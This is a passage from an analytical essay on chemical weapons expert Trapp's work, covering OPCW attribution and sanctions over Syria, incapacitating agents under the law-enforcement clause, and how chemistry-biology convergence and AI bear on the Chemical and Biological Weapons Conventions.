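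Trapp's position is in between, but closer to the supporters. He writes that the OPCW's ability to investigate violations, including who was responsible, "must not be questioned". But he wants to separate a state's compliance with the treaty from the guilt of individuals, which is a matter for courts. Military action and sanctions beyond those in the treaty are for other bodies, above all the Security Council. In 2019 he expected the new mandate to cause political tension and legal controversy, and said it remained to be seen how the OPCW would cope.

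Events then largely followed the sequence he had described. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to conclude that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites. Syria did not do so, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and to hold office, by 85 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. The OPCW had never before used the treaty's article on sanctions. Each step within the OPCW had worked, at least formally, but the process stopped at the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto and the members could not agree on any measures.

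The team went on to blame Syrian forces for attacks at Saraqib (second report, 2021) and Douma (third report, 2023). In its fourth report, in 2024, it attributed an attack at Marea to the Islamic State group, which makes it harder to argue that the team investigated only one side.

### The six recommendations of 2021

Trapp wrote the 2021 report with Cheng Tang, a former chair of the Scientific Advisory Board who had advised the Chinese delegation in the treaty talks. They make six recommendations:

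- The OPCW should strengthen its forensic and analytical capabilities and those of the laboratories it works with.
- The Executive Council should review members' compliance more systematically and use the clarification procedures more often. States could also volunteer to have others review their national systems.
- Members should encourage the Director-General to commission a study of a general attribution mechanism, one not limited to Syria.
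- Each state should make sure that it can prosecute people for chemical weapons crimes, and the OPCW should train police, prosecutors and judges.
- Members should review how the OPCW inspects industry, with small secret programmes and illegal purchasing networks in mind.
- International bodies that deal with chemical weapons should consult each other regularly, and the OPCW could host the meetings.

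The second would probably change the most. The International Atomic Energy Agency draws conclusions every year about each state it inspects, but the OPCW does not. The United States publishes assessments of other countries, which those countries often dispute. States have avoided requesting clarification mainly because a request looks like an accusation, and it would look less like one if the Council reviewed every member regularly. But the reviews would need either the acceptance of governments that dislike scrutiny or the votes of at least 28 Council members.

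The two authors are cautious about attribution and ask only for a study of the legal and practical questions, whereas other experts had proposed extending the Syrian team's mandate to other countries. One of the questions is about evidence. The OPCW began handing material to a UN body that prepares criminal cases in October 2020, and victims and campaign groups filed complaints in Sweden the following April. The team's standard of "reasonable grounds" can justify opening a case, but a criminal court needs stronger proof to convict.

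They are also sceptical about new treaties. Russia proposed a convention against chemical terrorism in 2016. They agree that police and courts in different countries need to cooperate better, but would rather do this under the existing treaty, with a special protocol if necessary, because a separate convention could create doubts about what the present ban covers.

### Syria after Assad and the halt in US funding

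President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024. In September 2026, ntv's *Syrien vernichtet Dutzende Chemiewaffen aus Assad-Ära* (2026) reported that the new government had found leftover chemical weapons, arrested people it held responsible and begun to destroy dozens of the weapons. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, visited Damascus in mid-October. The discovery largely settles the argument about whether Syria had given up everything. Assad's government had either hidden these weapons in 2013 or made them later, and either would have broken the treaty.

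This supports what Trapp said in 2013 about cooperation. The Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syrian officials for years and obtained some additional declarations, but the list of gaps did not get shorter. Neither the Council's deadline nor the loss of voting rights persuaded Assad to reveal the rest. Progress came when a new government replaced Assad's and wanted to get rid of the weapons. The earlier investigations were still useful because they kept the questions open and preserved evidence for trials.

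His warning about money has also become more pressing. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and warns that this puts critical work at risk. The OPCW may therefore lack money when its inspectors can achieve the most, now that Syria is cooperating. If members had moved more of the cost into the regular budget, as Trapp proposed in 2019, the work would depend less on one government's voluntary support, although the OPCW would still need its largest contributors to pay their share.

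## Assessing new science, from convergence to artificial intelligence

Trapp has also spent much of his career judging what new science might allow states or terrorists to do. The main difficulty is deciding when the OPCW should respond. If it waits until a technique is widely used, it may have to change its inspections after companies have built their plants and states have got used to the old rules. But reacting to the first alarming reports may hold back useful research because of a danger that never appears.

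The general purpose criterion makes the task easier because it covers agents that nobody has made yet. But new science can still weaken the treaty by shortening the time a state needs to build a weapon, moving production to plants that inspectors rarely visit, or making governments more willing to accept uses they had ruled out.

### Convergence and the limits of the Schedules

Trapp's main subject in this field is convergence, the growing overlap of chemistry and biology. Chemists can make many molecules that once came only from living things, biologists can use living cells to make chemicals, and both rely on the same automation and computing. This is awkward for arms control because chemical and biological weapons are covered by separate treaties, and only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

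Trapp helped write *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Balali-Mood, Steyn and colleagues, 2008), the report on the 2007 Zagreb workshop. In March 2008, a month before the Second Review Conference, he published *Advances in Science and Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention* in *Arms Control Today*, the Arms Control Association's magazine. The article discussed what states should do about such changes. Laboratories were testing more and more compounds, as the Bergen workshop had noted in 2002, and companies could move more quickly from the laboratory to full production. A state could therefore get through the early stages of a weapons programme sooner, while the ability to detect one had hardly improved.

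The later stages were still difficult, because a state would have to produce an agent in quantity, store it, deliver it and protect its own troops. Trapp still saw controlling access to chemicals and chemical plants as the main defence against terrorists, since he thought new discoveries would matter less to them than the materials they could obtain.

His main worry was that the Schedules could leave inspectors looking for the weapons of the past. Adding new compounds to them would not help much, because the strict limits of Schedule 1 would obstruct medical and industrial uses, and the thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 were so high that many of the compounds would escape inspection. As in his 2006 chapter, he preferred more inspections of "other chemical production facilities", and he now also asked for better information about each plant and better ways of choosing which to visit. Some developing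 countries objected that this would shift the burden of inspection onto them, since the chemical industry was expanding outside its old centres in western Europe, Japan and the United States.

Inspecting biological production more closely also risked reviving the disputes that had ended talks on a verification system for the BWC in 2001. Trapp warned that the conference might "set itself up for failure if it aimed too high", but that it could not ignore the problem either. His explanation of this dilemma was stronger than his solution, which left states to find "the right balance".

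The addition of Novichoks to Schedule 1 in 2019 supports Trapp's view that the Schedules adapt slowly. But it is not evidence that recent science had produced a new weapon, because these agents were already decades old.

### Incapacitating agents and the law-enforcement clause

In the same month, Trapp joined an online discussion in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about bioregulators, the natural chemicals that control functions such as blood pressure and sleep. The discussion began with "The Body's Own Bioweapons", an article by Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons. In his first contribution, Trapp remarked that the title could just as well have been "the body's own chemical weapons".

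The participants disagreed about the threat from terrorists. Tucker (2008) thought extremists might be able to exploit advanced biology within 10 or 20 years. Companies were already selling made-to-order DNA, and he saw the danger shifting from materials to knowledge. But he acknowledged that attackers would also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn from doing the work and from experienced colleagues.

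In *We may not have the right tools to control the emerging threat*, Trapp (2008) replied that such threats "can be exaggerated". He thought terrorists were far more likely to steal or divert something that already existed. He worried more about states outside the treaties and member states that might exploit unclear rules. So far he has been closer to the truth about terrorists. The Islamic State group used mustard gas, a weapon of the First World War, in its 2015 attack at Marea.

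Among the unclear rules, he was most concerned about the one that permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". A narrow reading allows police to use only riot control agents, such as tear gas, while a wider one also allows incapacitating agents, which can make people unconscious. Russian forces used an incapacitating agent in 2002 to end a siege in a Moscow theatre, and 129 of about 800 hostages died. Trapp pointed out that no toxic chemical is reliably non-lethal, because the effect depends on the dose, the victim's health and the place. A state could also develop and stockpile a new weapon and, if inspectors found it, claim it was for the police.

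Alan Pearson of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington proposed agreed criteria for deciding which chemicals and delivery systems were suitable for law enforcement. Trapp objected that the proposal seemed to assume that states had given up the narrow reading, which Pearson (2008) denied. In June, Trapp (2008) explained in *Defining legal boundaries for incapacitating weapons* that science made new candidate agents more likely but could not settle what the police were allowed to do with them. States had to answer that question even if nobody discovered anything new.

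He rightly saw this as a legal and political question and asked the 2008 conference to start discussing it. He later spoke about possible solutions at an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States did not answer the question until December 2021, when the Conference of the States Parties decided, by 85 votes to 10, that using such agents as aerosols for law enforcement was inconsistent with the treaty.

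### The 2010 study of dual-use technologies

Trapp wrote the chapter on bioregulators in Tucker's *Double-Edged Innovations* (2010), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The study examined 14 new technologies with both peaceful and hostile uses. It assessed each one on similar criteria, including how easily and how soon someone could misuse it and how well governments could control it. Readers could therefore compare an alarming technology with others, which made overreaction less likely.

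Trapp considered the risk from states significant and the risk from terrorists low. But he thought that if police forces adopted incapacitating agents, or similar drugs became common in medicine, criminals and terrorists would find them easier to steal. His evidence about states mostly concerned past programmes and continuing research, with only a few cases of use. He also doubted that anyone could make a truly non-lethal weapon of this kind. He therefore warned that governments might accept such a weapon because they wrongly believed it was safe.

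He thought the field was still young enough for rules to work, but that badly designed ones would obstruct medicine and scientific cooperation. He suggested combining licences, export controls, self-regulation by scientists and companies, and monitoring by civil society. He noted that most scientists did not know their work could be misused. He also expected the main surprises to come from combinations of fields, even where progress in each was gradual. He developed this idea ten years later with Martellini.

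### Risks and benefits in the 2019 report

In 2018 Trapp published a 35-page chapter, "Convergence of Chemistry and Biology, and Nanotechnology", in *Preventing Chemical Weapons*, edited by Crowley, Dando and Shang. The following year Trapp referred readers to it in his report for UNIDIR, where he listed five ways in which science affects compliance with the CWC:

- New discoveries could help a state to break out of the ban quickly, so the OPCW has to keep reviewing them.
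- Better forensic methods can help investigators find out who carried out an attack.
- Inspectors can use new equipment and new ways of analysing information.
- Changes in the chemical industry may require different routine inspections and inspectors with different skills.
- Contact with scientists and companies can make the treaty better known and encourage them to regulate themselves.

Trapp was fairly satisfied with the OPCW's ability to follow new science. The Scientific Advisory Board had grown from 20 members to 25, the Technical Secretariat had gained a full-time science adviser, and the OPCW was planning a new centre for chemistry and technology. He wanted it to work more closely with civil society groups, which can monitor events through public sources such as satellite images and social media.

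Better advice does not help much if member states ignore it, as they long ignored the board's advice on the analytical database. Trapp describes changes to equipment, the database and the Schedules as slow.

### *21st Century Prometheus*

Trapp's broadest statement on new technology is the introduction he wrote with Maurizio Martellini, of the University of Insubria in Italy, to a book they edited on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Trapp's own chapter is on chemical and biological risks. He did not write any of the chapters on artificial intelligence (AI), though Martellini co-wrote one. The introduction's remarks on AI therefore represent both editors, and it is impossible to tell who contributed which point.

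Martellini and Trapp (2020), in *21st Century Prometheus*, begin with the difficulty of predicting attacks. The usual method is to list possible attacks, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and prepare for the worst. One US assessment of biological terrorism generated more than five billion theoretical scenarios this way. Auditors found in 2012 that only two of the Department of Homeland Security's 12 response plans drew directly on its risk assessments, and seven did so indirectly. The editors conclude that governments should put more effort into general preparedness that would help in many kinds of emergency.

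They then argue that regulators need to assess technologies early because discoveries reach industry faster than they used to. But people tend to exaggerate what a new technology can do before they understand its limits. It also has to compete with established methods that work well and cost less, and using it may require practical skill that few people have. Regulators who forget this may adopt what the editors call "knee-jerk" rules. When the US Director of National Intelligence listed genome editing as a global threat in 2016, attackers in Syria were using an old method, chlorine, which armies had first used a century earlier.

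However, the editors do not think regulators can wait. Science sometimes advances in leaps, especially when researchers combine previously separate fields. Their example is convergence, in which chemists and biologists now use robotics, new manufacturing methods and AI that finds patterns in very large datasets. Any one of these could bring major changes, and the effects of combining them are harder to foresee.

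The editors also see risk shifting from materials and equipment to information, partly because of AI. They call this "dematerialization", and write that AI's ability to store and analyse huge amounts of data could, in theory, make physical materials less essential to a threat. Their example is an attack on a country's infrastructure by a computer worm like Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

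This is the least convincing part of the introduction. A cyberattack can cause a chemical accident, but only because the chemicals are already at the plant. Someone who wants to use a poison still has to obtain one, however much they know. AI can make information easier to find, which is important, but controls on materials remain useful.

They also argue that new tools are spreading around the world, and that smaller groups can increasingly do tasks that once needed a large institution. But users still need scientific understanding and tacit knowledge. New science does not automatically lead to new weapons, because laws, funding, public expectations and scientific standards influence what researchers do.

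Finally, the editors argue that laws will always be slower than technology. Governments should therefore rely less on prevention alone and more on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident. Schools and universities should teach ethics as part of science. Laboratories and companies should adopt voluntary compliance systems like those they already use for safety and quality. The editors also want scientists and engineers to work more closely with diplomats.

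The editors write that traditional arms control is "becoming out-dated and less likely to succeed", yet conclude that the basic structure of the treaties is "still valid" and only the definitions and procedures need updating. These statements are hard to reconcile, but they may mean that states should keep the bans, revise the technical rules more often and prepare for violations that still occur. For the CWC, the editors want inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals to take account of convergence and new manufacturing methods, much as Trapp had proposed in 2008.

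### What professional norms can do

Martellini and Trapp call stronger ethical responsibility among scientists and engineers "the only practical solution" to the slowness of law. However, a code of conduct will not restrain someone who has decided to ignore it. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had recruited university-trained chemists and biologists.

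Norms can still influence the people such a group depends on. A supplier may refuse an order, a colleague may report something suspicious, and a company may check who its customers are. In Tucker's 2010 study, Amy Smithson describes how companies that make DNA to order agreed to screen requests for dangerous sequences, and proposes that makers of chemical equipment do something similar. This works only if most companies join, because a determined buyer can look for one that has not joined.

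Professional norms are weakest against a state that has its own laboratories and suppliers and can punish anyone who talks, the kind of actor Trapp had worried about most in 2008. Against such a state, ethics cannot replace inspections, export controls and sanctions. The two editors partly accept this when they write that a culture of responsibility supplements laws and their enforcement.

Resilience has an advantage here because it does not depend on the attacker's beliefs. A well-prepared hospital can treat the victims of a terrorist, a government or an industrial accident. But resilience can only reduce the harm from an attack, and poorer countries have less money for it.

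### Artificial intelligence since 2020

Trapp does not appear to have published anything specifically about AI since 2021, although a limited web search may have missed a talk or a chapter. None of the six recommendations he and Tang made that year is about AI. Readers can still compare his earlier expectations with what has happened.

Specialists have discussed the subject at Spiez CONVERGENCE, a conference series run by Spiez Laboratory, one of Trapp's clients. Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) describes the series' purpose as considering how combined fields of science could affect the CWC, the BWC and export controls. In 2022, researchers the organisers had invited to speak warned that AI for discovering medicines could also be misused to design toxic chemicals.

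The warning fits what Trapp wrote in 2008 about faster discovery, and what he and Martellini wrote about combining fields. It does not show that the later stages of making a weapon have become easy. In January 2025, an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report. The report found that AI could already give some help with chemical and biological weapons, but that real attempts to develop them still required substantial additional resources and expertise.

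The second edition, in February 2026, was less reassuring. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop such weapons. The experts also found it difficult to judge how much practical barriers still held people back. Trapp's argument has relied on tacit knowledge since 2008. A chatbot may replace some of that knowledge by answering follow-up questions and helping to correct mistakes, as an experienced colleague would, but it cannot supply materials or manual skill.

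AI may also weaken the professional norms that Martellini and Trapp wanted to strengthen. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice no longer has to approach an expert who might refuse or call the police. AI companies can take over part of this role by monitoring how people use their models, but they cannot monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.

The OPCW has responded faster than it did to the board's advice on the database. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told experts in Berlin in June 2024 that AI posed a "high risk", according to The National's *Morocco to host talks on worrying prospect of AI chemical weapons* (2024). That October, Morocco hosted a conference in Rabat on AI and the CWC. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* describes it as a meeting of AI experts, policymakers and diplomats, who also discussed how AI could help carry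 out the treaty. Trapp had made a similar point in 2019, when he listed new tools for analysing information among the benefits of science.

The OPCW also created a temporary working group on AI, with a two-year term starting in 2025, according to C4ISRNET's *Leaders wrestle with a potent mix* (2024). The Scientific Advisory Board's review of the group's report should help catch exaggerated claims. But AI models change a lot in two years, so parts of the report may be out of date when it appears. Shorter updates between the main reports would reduce this problem.

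Specialists are also debating whether the treaties can keep up with new science. *Bold New Bioweapons*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that biotechnology, now combined with AI, has outgrown the scope and detail of the BWC, although the treaty remains the foundation of biological security. Martellini and Trapp were more confident about the treaties' legal structure, but they too wanted to update the definitions, so the practical difference is smaller than it first appears. The BWC's lack of an inspection system is a more serious weakness, which updated definitions would not correct.
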